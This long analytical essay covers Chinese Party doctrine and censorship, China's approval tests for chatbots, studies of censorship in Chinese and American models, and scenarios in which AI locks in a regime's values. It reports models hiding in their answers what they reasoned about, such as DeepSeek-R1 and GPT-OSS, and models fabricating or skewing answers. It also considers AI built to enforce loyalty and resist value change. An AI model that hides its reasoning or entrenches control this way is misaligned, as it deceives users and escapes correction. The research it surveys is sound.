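In April 2013 the Central Committee's General Office sent officials Document No. 9, a confidential warning against seven ideas. One was "universal values", the claim that freedom, democracy and human rights hold for everyone at all times. Document No. 9 warned that people would use these values to replace the Party's own. The other ideas included constitutional democracy, civil society and an independent press. A Chinese court later sentenced Gao Yu, a journalist in her seventies, to seven years in prison for leaking the document abroad, and an appeal court reduced the sentence to five.

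The Party can point out that Western governments have invoked universal values selectively, for instance when they invaded Iraq, and that Marx thought talk of rights often concealed the interests of property owners. But Western hypocrisy doesn't show that freedom of speech is worthless to people in China. The Party prefers the phrase "shared values", probably because it lets each government interpret the values for its own people. "Universal values" would give those people a standard for judging their government.

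Document No. 9 also warned against "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its right to rule. That January, Xi had explained the concern by blaming the Soviet collapse partly on people who rejected Lenin, Stalin and the history of the Soviet party. He also said that nobody should use the period after 1978 to discredit the one before it, or the reverse. Since 2021, defaming heroes and martyrs has been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison for questioning the official account of Chinese deaths in a clash with Indian troops.

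The restrictions make it harder to examine even the Party's own successes. In their account of 1978, Teiwes and Sun several times cite *Yanhuang Chunqiu*, a Beijing history magazine that published retired officials' recollections. In 2016 the authorities replaced its management, and its founder said the magazine he had run no longer existed. People who can't learn how an earlier mistake happened will find it harder to recognize a similar one.

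In 2015 the Party also made "improper discussion" of major central policies a disciplinary offence for its members, and within weeks it had expelled the editor of Xinjiang Daily partly on this ground. Its discipline officials said that the rule was aimed at people who keep quiet in meetings and complain afterwards. The Party constitution gives members the right to criticize policies in meetings and send objections up to the Central Committee, as long as they carry out the policy in the meantime. A Party organization that objects and is overruled must keep its disagreement out of public view. Many companies and armies have similar rules, but their members can usually discuss the organization's purpose with outsiders or start another organization.

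The limits have clearly tightened since 1978. Cai Xia, a retired professor at the Central Party School, where Sun Changjiang wrote his article, called the Party a "political zombie" in a private talk that leaked in 2020. The Party expelled her and stopped her pension. Her language was much harsher than Sun's, and she was attacking a living leader. But Sun and Wu Jiang had also criticized what many senior officials considered sacred, yet they found protectors.

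### Self-revolution

Xi calls the Party's way of correcting itself "self-revolution", which official translators usually render as "self-reform". He connects it with a conversation in 1945, when the educator Huang Yanpei asked Mao how the Communists would escape the cycle in which Chinese dynasties rose, decayed and fell. Mao said they would do it through democracy, by letting the people supervise the government. In November 2021 Xi said the Party had found a second answer, which was to reform itself.

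In practice, this mostly means discipline. The Party studies its doctrine, holds sessions of criticism and self-criticism, inspects its branches and punishes corruption. By its own count, it opened more than four million disciplinary cases in Xi's first decade. Some brought down very powerful people, including Zhou Yongkang, a former Standing Committee member who had controlled the police. These cases suggest that the system is not just for show, though Zhou was also a political danger to Xi.

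The objection is that the Party acts as judge in its own case. Its inspectors work under the leadership of the Central Committee, and no one in the system can realistically investigate the general secretary. The Guangming Daily article made much the same point about theories when it said that an indictment can't prove itself. Self-revolution also has a fixed purpose. In Xinhua's *Full text of resolution on Party Constitution amendment* (2022), the congress says these efforts will ensure that the Party "remains the strong leadership core". Given that purpose, the Party can find that its officials are corrupt or that a policy failed, but it can't conclude that someone else should govern.

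A defender could reply that every political system has someone whom nobody else supervises. Supreme courts decide the extent of their own powers, and legislatures write their own ethics rules. The Party has also corrected errors larger than any that most democracies have made. But voters can replace a legislature, and a legislature can usually change the constitution that a court interprets, while nobody outside the Party has that kind of power over it.

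Its largest corrections have also come late. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward, and Mao removed him. The Party retreated from the worst policies in 1961 and 1962, while Mao was still in charge, but by then tens of millions of people had died. It cleared Peng's name in December 1978, four years after his death and two years after Mao's. The Party has therefore been able to correct disastrous methods while the leader responsible was alive, but it judged him only after his death.

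### Ends and the right to choose them

The Party's record gives good reason to expect that it will change its means again, including in ways that would shock today's members. The record also suggests that the Party may change how it ranks its values. The largest such change came in December 1978, when the Party replaced class struggle with modernization as its main work. Luo Ruiqing had called the slogan about class struggle "a club for beating people" the year before, while helping to draft a speech on the army. After the change, officials who had spent twenty years looking for class enemies had to attract investment.

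The Party's record of revising its ends is less clear. Besides harmony and beauty, it has added national rejuvenation, now its main public goal. It has also dropped at least one end, world revolution. Its 1969 constitution promised to help overthrow imperialism and abolish exploitation worldwide, whereas today the Party promises "world peace" and "common development". Many who fought for world revolution thought they owed it to the workers of other countries, so it was arguably an end in itself and not only a means to communism. The Party stopped pursuing it and later stopped mentioning it, without openly debating whether it had been wrong to want it. This is a precedent for losing an end through neglect, but the leadership has never publicly concluded that one of the Party's highest ends was mistaken.

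The power to decide has shifted within the leadership. In his 1978 speech, Hua asked officials to address their reports to the Central Committee instead of to him and to stop calling him "Wise Leader". The Party later banned personality cults. Its constitution still contains the ban, and also requires every member to uphold Xi's position as the core. The leadership has shared its power with others much less. In 1987 the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, planned to separate the Party from the government, but leaders abandoned the plan after 1989. The 1987 congress also allowed a few more candidates than seats for the Central Committee, and a prominent conservative lost his place as a result. Villagers gained the right to elect their own committees, but these decide only local matters, and the Party has increasingly put its own branch secretaries in charge of them.

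The Party has never let anyone outside it overrule it on the country's goals, and it has seldom let even its own members discuss them freely. The 1979 theory conference came closest to free discussion, but Deng set limits on it after ten weeks.

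## Which values does China already require of its AI systems?

The Party's limits on debate also apply to chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to make it uphold the core socialist values, and officials have since set tests with pass marks to check that it does. These tests are the most concrete evidence of how the Party puts its values into AI, although they mostly cover what an AI may say rather than what it may do.

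### Twelve values and a list of bans

The Party adopted its list of core socialist values at the 2012 congress and divides them by level.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| The country | Prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony |
| Society | Freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law |
| The individual | Patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness |

In Party usage, democracy and the rule of law both operate under Party leadership, so the list doesn't commit the Party to elections it could lose or courts it can't overrule.

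Seven Chinese central government agencies applied the core socialist values to AI in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires AI services to uphold these values. It bans output containing incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, anything that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity or false information. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and to respect privacy and intellectual property, as many other countries' laws do.

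In practice, the bans in Article 4 determine which values a chatbot has to follow. It could comply without ever endorsing freedom or justice, but if it argued for competitive elections, that might count as incitement to overturn the socialist system.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, and nothing in the Measures covers an AI that works only for the leadership. A leader who wanted a frank estimate of local government debt, or of how many people believe the official news, would have good reason to use an unfiltered model. The Measures are therefore better evidence of what the Party wants the public to read than of the values it would give an AI that advised the Politburo.

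### Thirty-one risks

Regulators needed measurable criteria to enforce Article 4. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied them in February 2024 in a document numbered TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the security assessment in the Measures. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry.

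TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and repeat the bans in Article 4 almost word for word. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

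| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to questions meant to provoke risky content | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
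| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A model could get about half of the political questions wrong and still reach the 90 per cent mark, provided it made no mistakes on anything else. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight political risks, which makes 400 out of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. The refusal test is stricter, and regulators can run their own tests.

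The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, so it has to teach the model acceptable answers. Pupils who ask why the Party leads the country, for example, should get an explanation.

The rules extend to training data. Companies may not collect it from any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". In 2024, TC260 also barred them from training on information that China blocks, which, taken literally, would exclude Wikipedia.

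Chinese standards marked "GB/T" are formally recommendations. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Getting a chatbot approved

Suppose a small company in Chengdu wants to launch a chatbot that helps pupils with history homework. Under the Measures and the two standards, it would take roughly these steps.

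1. It chooses a model. If it builds on another company's foundation model, the 2024 document requires one that the regulator already has on file.
2. It filters the training data and keeps records of where the data came from.
3. It compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords and the three question banks, then trains the model further until it passes.
4. It assesses itself or hires an outside assessor, and records for each requirement whether the service conforms. The company's legal representative signs the report, along with the people in charge of safety and of legal review.
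5. It submits the assessment and files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
6. After the launch, it updates the keywords every week and the questions every month, and employs people to monitor the answers. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model, for example by retraining, and inform the authorities.

The company must also watch its users. In 2024 TC260 said companies should take action, such as suspending service, when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limit, which it must announce.

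Under the final Measures, only services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people need this approval, although the draft would have required an assessment from every provider (Library of Congress, 2023). A public chatbot can easily fit that description. According to official figures quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Regulators also check companies later. After a campaign in 2025, they reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

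### From bans to guidance

In late November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on the online environment. Xi said that "Internet chaos pollutes social morals" and called for a crackdown on those who profit from it, according to *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025). The leaders also discussed using AI to monitor public opinion and detect undesirable trends early.

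Soon afterwards Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, published an article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. He asked the authorities to "strengthen value guidance over algorithms" so that technology would help spread the core socialist values and cultivate "noble aesthetic tastes". This is more ambitious than Article 4. A recommendation system could comply with the bans just by removing forbidden videos, but Zhao would also want it to promote edifying ones. His article is only a city official's proposal, however. Grey predicts that credit scores and job searches will come to reward conformity, but nothing he quotes from Zhao or Xi goes nearly that far.

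Newer rules cover AI that imitates a person, such as a virtual girlfriend. The regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft called for companies to remind people to take a break after two hours, to bring in a human when a user talked about suicide, and to train on material that reflects the core socialist values and traditional culture. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom humanlike agents ahead of the rules. Many Western parents would support the protections for lonely or suicidal users. The rules also extend the Party's values to conversations that people may treat as friendships, where persuasion could work better than in a politics class.

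### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Princeton's Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media.

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. Chinese models also gave more answers that were wrong in every important respect, about 22 per cent for DeepSeek, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. An invented answer like that may do more damage than a refusal, because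 a user who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further.

Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the gap besides regulation. If Chinese training data were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the gap. Models did refuse less in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply weaker, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap shrank on those. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, which may be because it came out before the Measures took effect or because it came from a university. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause, though their study can't prove it. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and most of the models they tested date from that year.

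In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared newer DeepSeek models with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Party claims in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 5 per cent of those in English, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

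CAISI is not neutral. When its parent agency, NIST, announced the results, the commerce secretary called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and praised American dominance. Still, Pan and Xu, who are academics, used different questions and got results in the same direction.

The newest model with a published CAISI censorship score is Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. CAISI found that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. The difference between languages suggests the company worried mainly about readers in China. These figures can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek figures, because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions.

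### What the model reasons and what it answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that archives censored Chinese articles. For comparison, they added 20 topics unconnected with China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

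They then counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and how many of those also appeared in the answer. If four appeared in the reasoning and one in the answer, the score was 25 per cent. For 12 topics the model returned nothing or an error message. For another 72, about 11 per cent, the score was zero, meaning the model reasoned about the topic but didn't mention it in the answer. This happened most often with legal institutions, political ideology and history, and not at all with the comparison topics, technology or the environment. In a further test, they gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answers with the original ones, which tended to leave out references to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilization.

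A word count is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the word. A model's reasoning and answer can also differ for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers gave models exam questions with a hint from a leaked answer key. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B sometimes acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was comparatively open about it. A gap between reasoning and answer is therefore not by itself a sign of censorship, but the topics on which DeepSeek shows that gap suggest censorship in its case.

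If Qiu and colleagues are right, the model could still write about the sensitive material despite the filtering of its training data, and something in later training or in DeepSeek's online service kept it out of the answer. This kind of censorship would then be fairly easy to reverse, because the information would still be in the model.

### Models from other countries

Companies in America and elsewhere also give their models values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe well-known political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results varied with the language of the question and the region the model came from, and Western models also differed from one another. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering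 controversial questions. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

Anthropic says it tries to make its model Claude even-handed, and Fortune (2026) reports that Claude scored 94 per cent on a test of this. Anthropic wrote and marked the test itself, so it still decides what counts as even-handed.

Chinese censorship affects American models as well. A study in *Nature*, as described by Fortune, used more than three million Chinese-language documents from one open dataset to examine how Chinese propaganda gets into training data. It found no sign that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American companies' models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a program that tells sanitized Chinese text from other text with 91 per cent accuracy, and reports some evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. An OECD incident database entry, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship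 and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), reports that the main American models often refuse to criticize authoritarian leaders such as Xi but readily criticize democratic ones. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it deserves some caution.

China and the United States differ mainly in who chooses an AI's values and whether people can choose a model with different ones. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI that met his administration's idea of neutrality, which puts political pressure on companies. But an American who dislikes one company's model can lawfully use another's, including a Chinese one. In China, every approved public chatbot has to meet the same political requirements.

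### Predefined values in Wuhan

Chatbot companies usually add the Party's values to a model after most of its training, but researchers in Wuhan are working on AI that would have values from the start. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for CSET, describes two projects in the city. In one, Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are bringing AI into local industry. The other comes from an institute that Peking University set up there in 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, formerly taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

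Zhu thinks that AI can become generally intelligent only by acting in a real or simulated environment, an approach called embodiment. Language models learn from a fixed collection of text, whereas an embodied AI would learn by exploring and observing the results. It would need values to give it a reason to explore one thing rather than another. A robot that valued tidiness, for example, would learn about cupboards before rivers.

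The institute has built a "large-scale social simulator", which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services, and one of the developers describes a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out a policy before adopting it. Zhu expects it to help monitor people's movements and provide "early warning". China's main science funding agency has called for such research, and CSET expects a national rollout if Wuhan succeeds.

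According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers give the AI "pre-defined values", partly to protect the Party's priorities, and these values ensure that what it learns conforms to the Party's needs. The link to the Party is the researchers' interpretation. In the statements they quote, the developers mention a "value-driven" system and simulated people with needs and emotions, which could describe an ordinary technical design. The researchers also report no test of whether the method works.

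If it did work, it could be harder to undo than a chatbot's refusals. When a chatbot knows about a forbidden subject but refuses to discuss it, a company can retrain it to answer. An AI whose values had determined what it learned might know so little about the subject that it would have to learn much of it from scratch.

### Changing the values later

Regulators can easily change what chatbots must say, because the rules tie AI to whatever the Party currently teaches rather than to a fixed set of values. The Measures refer to the core socialist values without defining them, so even a large change of doctrine might not require a new law. If these rules had existed in 2022, when the Party abruptly dropped most of its zero-Covid policy, a company would have trained its chatbot in October to defend the policy. By December it would have had new keywords and test questions, and the chatbot could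 have explained why reopening was correct. But users and chatbots have no part in deciding what the new teaching should be.

The Party has less control over Chinese models once people abroad have downloaded them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, so anyone can download and retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided. Most companies that build on a Chinese model won't do this, and Qiu and colleagues warn that they may unknowingly pass on its restrictions. Pan and Xu mention that GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, raised this concern.

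A foreign government or company can remove many of these limits at modest cost by retraining the model. A Chinese company could do so just as easily, but the retrained model would fail the refusal test, so the company couldn't lawfully offer it to the public in China.

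## Would a Party holding transformative AI lock in its values or leave room for reflection?

Officials in Beijing can, within a few weeks, change what China's chatbots teach. Changing the values of an AI that ran the police, the army and the civil service might be much harder, especially if an earlier leadership had built it to resist such changes. The Party's present goals, and any mistakes in them, could then last a very long time.

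### How lock-in would work

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how values could become locked in. It counts values as locked in once powerful actors will almost certainly choose from a much smaller set of values than before, though society may keep changing within that set. William MacAskill develops the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group in Oxford.

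Lock-in begins with an exact record of the values. When a ruler leaves instructions, successors have to interpret them, and the meaning shifts. A government with AGI could train a system to understand its values in detail, including how to apply them to unforeseen cases, and store exact copies in several places. The AI's values might still drift as it learned, if they depended on many separate habits of thought, as human values seem to. The government could correct for this by reloading the original from time to time to check the working copies. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Party leaders in 2335 could similarly ask an AI from 2035 whether a reform was faithful to Xi Jinping Thought.

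The AI also needs the power to enforce the values. Rulers can't always count on human enforcers to obey. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army corps based near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in the city, though other commanders obeyed. A court later sent him to prison. Robot soldiers and AI police with the right loyalties would not refuse, and they could also stop anyone from building AI with different loyalties.

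Succession has also allowed change in China, most of all after Mao's death. An AI doesn't die, and medicine developed with AI might keep human leaders alive much longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. In a less strange scenario, leaders could choose the preferences of the AIs that came after them. If such AIs made up most of the population, the regime might have sincere support and little need for surveillance.

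Finally, outsiders must be unable to overturn the arrangement. This requires either that one power dominates the world or that defence becomes so much easier than attack that each power is safe within its own borders. New inventions must also stop upsetting the balance, which MacAskill thinks could happen once society has discovered nearly everything it can. In Marx's terms, the productive forces would have stopped growing, so they would no longer put pressure on old relations of production. Marx's theory would then give no reason to expect further change, whether or not society had reached communism.

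### The arithmetic of persistence

If a set of values has the same chance *p* of fundamental change every year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time until that chance falls to one half, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) years.

| Yearly chance of fundamental change | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
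| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

The Party has ruled for 77 years, but we can't infer much about *p* from that. There has been one fundamental change in that time, or about 1.3 per cent a year, if the turn of 1978 counts, and none if only losing power counts. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of losing power each year would still have a 46 per cent chance of lasting 77 years.

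Suppose the yearly chance that the Party's values change is 1 per cent, with 0.9 percentage points coming from leaders' deaths, rebellions and foreign pressure, and 0.1 from leaders changing their own minds. If AI removed every cause except the last, only the leaders' willingness to reconsider could still change those values, and the half-life would rise to almost 700 years.

A regime could also lower *p* over time. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the 40 after that. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, 5 per cent in the second, and half as much in each later one. Their chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 per cent. With a constant *p*, the chance of lasting forever is zero. The early years therefore matter most, and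 a government could pass the point of no return well before it had the technology for permanent rule.

### The case for lock-in, one premise at a time

The prediction that the Party would lock in its values rests on four premises:

1. The Party gets AI that reliably does what it wants.
2. Its leaders want to make their rule or their values permanent.
3. Nobody inside or outside China can stop them.
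4. What they make permanent leaves no way to revise the Party's ends.

This analysis assumes that AI can be reliably controlled, but lock-in requires an unusually demanding form of control. An AI that slightly misread its instructions might cause no trouble for a decade but, over several centuries, still lead the country somewhere nobody intended.

Xi's talk of escaping the dynastic cycle is good evidence that China's leaders want at least Party rule to be permanent. MacAskill argues that rulers of any kind have a reason to want permanence: holding power helps them protect whatever they value, so giving it up can seem reckless even to someone with good intentions. A Chinese leader who sincerely wanted common prosperity might fear that a successor would abandon it. But the Party has several times given up things it valued, such as central planning, in ways that helped it stay in power. This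 suggests that its leaders would take more care to preserve its rule than its values.

Inside China, the leaders would first have to agree on whom the AI would obey. Anyone who expected to lose that argument permanently would have a strong reason to resist before the system was finished. Outside China, the main obstacle is the United States, whose models are still some months ahead. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts the common belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage. A commenter on the June 2026 LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* says that most people who talk about such an advantage are guessing. The Party could still lock in its rule at home without dominating other countries, since few governments would risk war with a nuclear-armed China to change how it is run.

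A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, objects that several undying powers with different values might fight or compete forever, and that natural selection among them would keep changing the result. Two possible answers in MacAskill's paper are that each power could defend what it holds indefinitely, or that the powers could sign treaties and build AI to enforce them. Neither outcome is certain, so lock-in seems more likely within China than across the world.

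The last premise is the weakest, because someone would have to tell the AI exactly what to preserve. Xi Jinping Thought contains conflicting claims and no rule for ranking them. If the leaders told an AI to enforce the Party constitution to the letter, it would protect Party leadership, but also the national congress's power to amend the text, the ban on personality cults, and members' right to criticize policies in meetings. That might be a freer system than the present one. A general secretary who didn't want it would have to tell the AI to follow his own wishes instead, and the outcome would then depend on what those wishes were and whether he changed his mind.

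Together, the premises make permanent Party rule in China plausible if the Party has AI it can control. They give less support to the idea that the doctrine of the 2020s would last forever, and even less to the idea that it would govern everyone.

### Lock-in without a decision

A leadership could lock in its values intentionally, by choosing certain values and building AI to protect them, but lock-in could also happen by default, without any such choice. An education ministry might give every pupil an AI tutor that taught the approved history, a personnel department might use AI to check officials' loyalty, and the police might keep a monitoring system after the emergency that justified it had ended. A later government could reverse any of these decisions, but after thirty years few people would have heard the objections to them, and those in charge would have grown up with the system and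 passed its loyalty checks.

Such measures can begin for good reasons. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring new dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make, and surveillance would help prevent their use. Another commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* expects the Party to realize that AI could enforce loyalty and conformity better than people can. The Party could adopt AI for that purpose just to save money on inspectors, without any plan for the distant future.

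The Party seems more likely to lock in its values by default than deliberately. Its rules for chatbots already follow whatever it currently teaches, and if it extended that approach to more powerful systems, the same people would decide what to teach even if the teaching changed. Default lock-in is also easier to prevent, because leaders who noticed the danger could act without giving up power. They could put expiry dates on emergency measures, keep an uncensored archive, and let some universities use unfiltered models.

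### Comfortable, but far from the best

Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, argue against a Chinese lead in AI even though they think the average person under the Party might live fairly well. They call the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans tragic, but say it would count for little in a total that included trillions of future beings, most of whom would probably be culturally Han Chinese. They also think repression might ease once rebellion became impossible. Central planning has usually worked badly, but they say a superintelligent planner could avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward and perhaps compete with markets.

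A Party that stopped people from revising their moral ideas could give everyone a decent life and still lose most of the value that the future might have had. In recent centuries, people came to take more account of the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. If that process is unfinished, the best future may depend on moral ideas that would seem strange today, and a society is more likely to find them if it lets people disagree and takes odd proposals seriously. Xi Jinping Thought is unlikely to contain the whole moral truth, if there is one. Even if there isn't, a process that includes many points of view should produce results that more people can accept.

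The conclusion depends on how much better the best future is than a comfortable one. If a comfortable future is worth 1 and the best is worth 100, an open society with a one in ten chance of the best future and a nine in ten chance of a comfortable one has an expected value of 10.9, compared with 1 for a society locked into comfort. If the best is worth only 2, the open society's expected value falls to 1.1, and a one in ten risk of a future worth 0 would cancel its advantage. People who think health, company and interesting work are most of what matters will value the best future at closer to 2.

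The persecution of minorities probably deserves more weight than it gets in this argument. Uyghurs may be a small part of any future population, but how a government treats people it doesn't need is evidence of how it would treat others who can't resist it. After AGI, that group could include most human workers and possibly a great many digital minds.

Taiwan's role in this argument is to separate Chinese culture from Party rule. It shares much of the mainland's heritage but is far more liberal, with competitive elections, a free press and, since 2019, same-sex marriage, so Chinese culture is compatible with a liberal society. But Taiwan is much smaller than the mainland, has a different colonial history and depended on American protection, so it can't show what the mainland would be like without the Party.

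Supporters of the argument also claim that moral innovation has come mainly from the West, but this is an untested impression with obvious counterexamples. In the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care for strangers as much as for their own families. Kang Youwei, a late Qing reformer, wrote a book about a future without nations, racial divisions or inequality between men and women, in which people would eventually stop eating animals. The West also produced scientific racism and fascism, as well as the Marxism that the Party now enforces. A fair test would need a list of moral innovations compiled by someone who didn't know where each came from. The case for open debate doesn't depend on the result, since Kang published little of his book in his lifetime and a government that suppresses strange books would also lose future works like it.

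### Aschenbrenner and Amodei on a Chinese lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts more weight on force. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would remove nearly every threat that has ended dictatorships. AI could check each citizen for signs of dissent, and a leader with robot police and soldiers would not have to fear a coup. Aschenbrenner says he wants democracies to win partly because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can correct their errors. This is a good reason to oppose permanent rule by the Party, but it applies equally to permanent rule by an American president.

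Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that nothing about AI guarantees that democracy will win. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he names the Party as the greatest risk among governments because it combines strong AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. He says Chinese people would be the most likely victims. He also discusses the danger that democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, could misuse the same power.

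Both men have a financial interest in the policies they recommend, since Amodei sells AI and Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology leaders have promoted the race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and AI could clearly strengthen a police state, but more is needed to show that an American lead would leave the future open.

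### Would a secure Party relax?

If nobody could overthrow the Party, its leaders might have less reason to silence people. Small drones could disable anyone who attempted violence, so the police would not need to arrest critics in advance. Citizens would still be unable to change their government, but they could criticize it freely, which would be a large improvement.

One reply is that established dictatorships have seldom relaxed in this way. The Party is much richer and better armed than it was in 2012, yet its censorship is stricter. Another reply is that speech is worth less when it can't change anything, although people would still rather complain freely than go to prison for it.

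Some authoritarian parties have given up their monopoly on power. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that ruling parties in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia accepted democracy while they were still strong, because they expected to win elections. Taiwan's Kuomintang ended martial law in 1987 and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. But by Slater and Wong's account, such parties had usually also seen signs that their support was past its peak, and thought it better to concede early. A Party with loyal AI would be confident enough to concede, but it would not have a similar reason to do so early.

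Defenders can also point out that the Party tells members to develop its doctrine "constantly" and has changed its methods and priorities before. A doctrine that its holders keep revising is less dangerous to lock in than a fixed one. However, the leadership decides what counts as development. Past revisions usually followed a leader's death or a failure that threatened the leadership, and AI could make both rarer.

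### Confucian communism

A Party that kept power might still have good ideas about what to do with abundance. Bell (2026) argues in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* that China's official culture combines Confucianism and communism, which both offer ideas about life after scarcity. Confucians and communists both want to free people from material need. Confucians then hope for humane and harmonious relationships, beginning with the family and extending outwards, while communists hope people will do creative work and leave the labour that society requires to machines.

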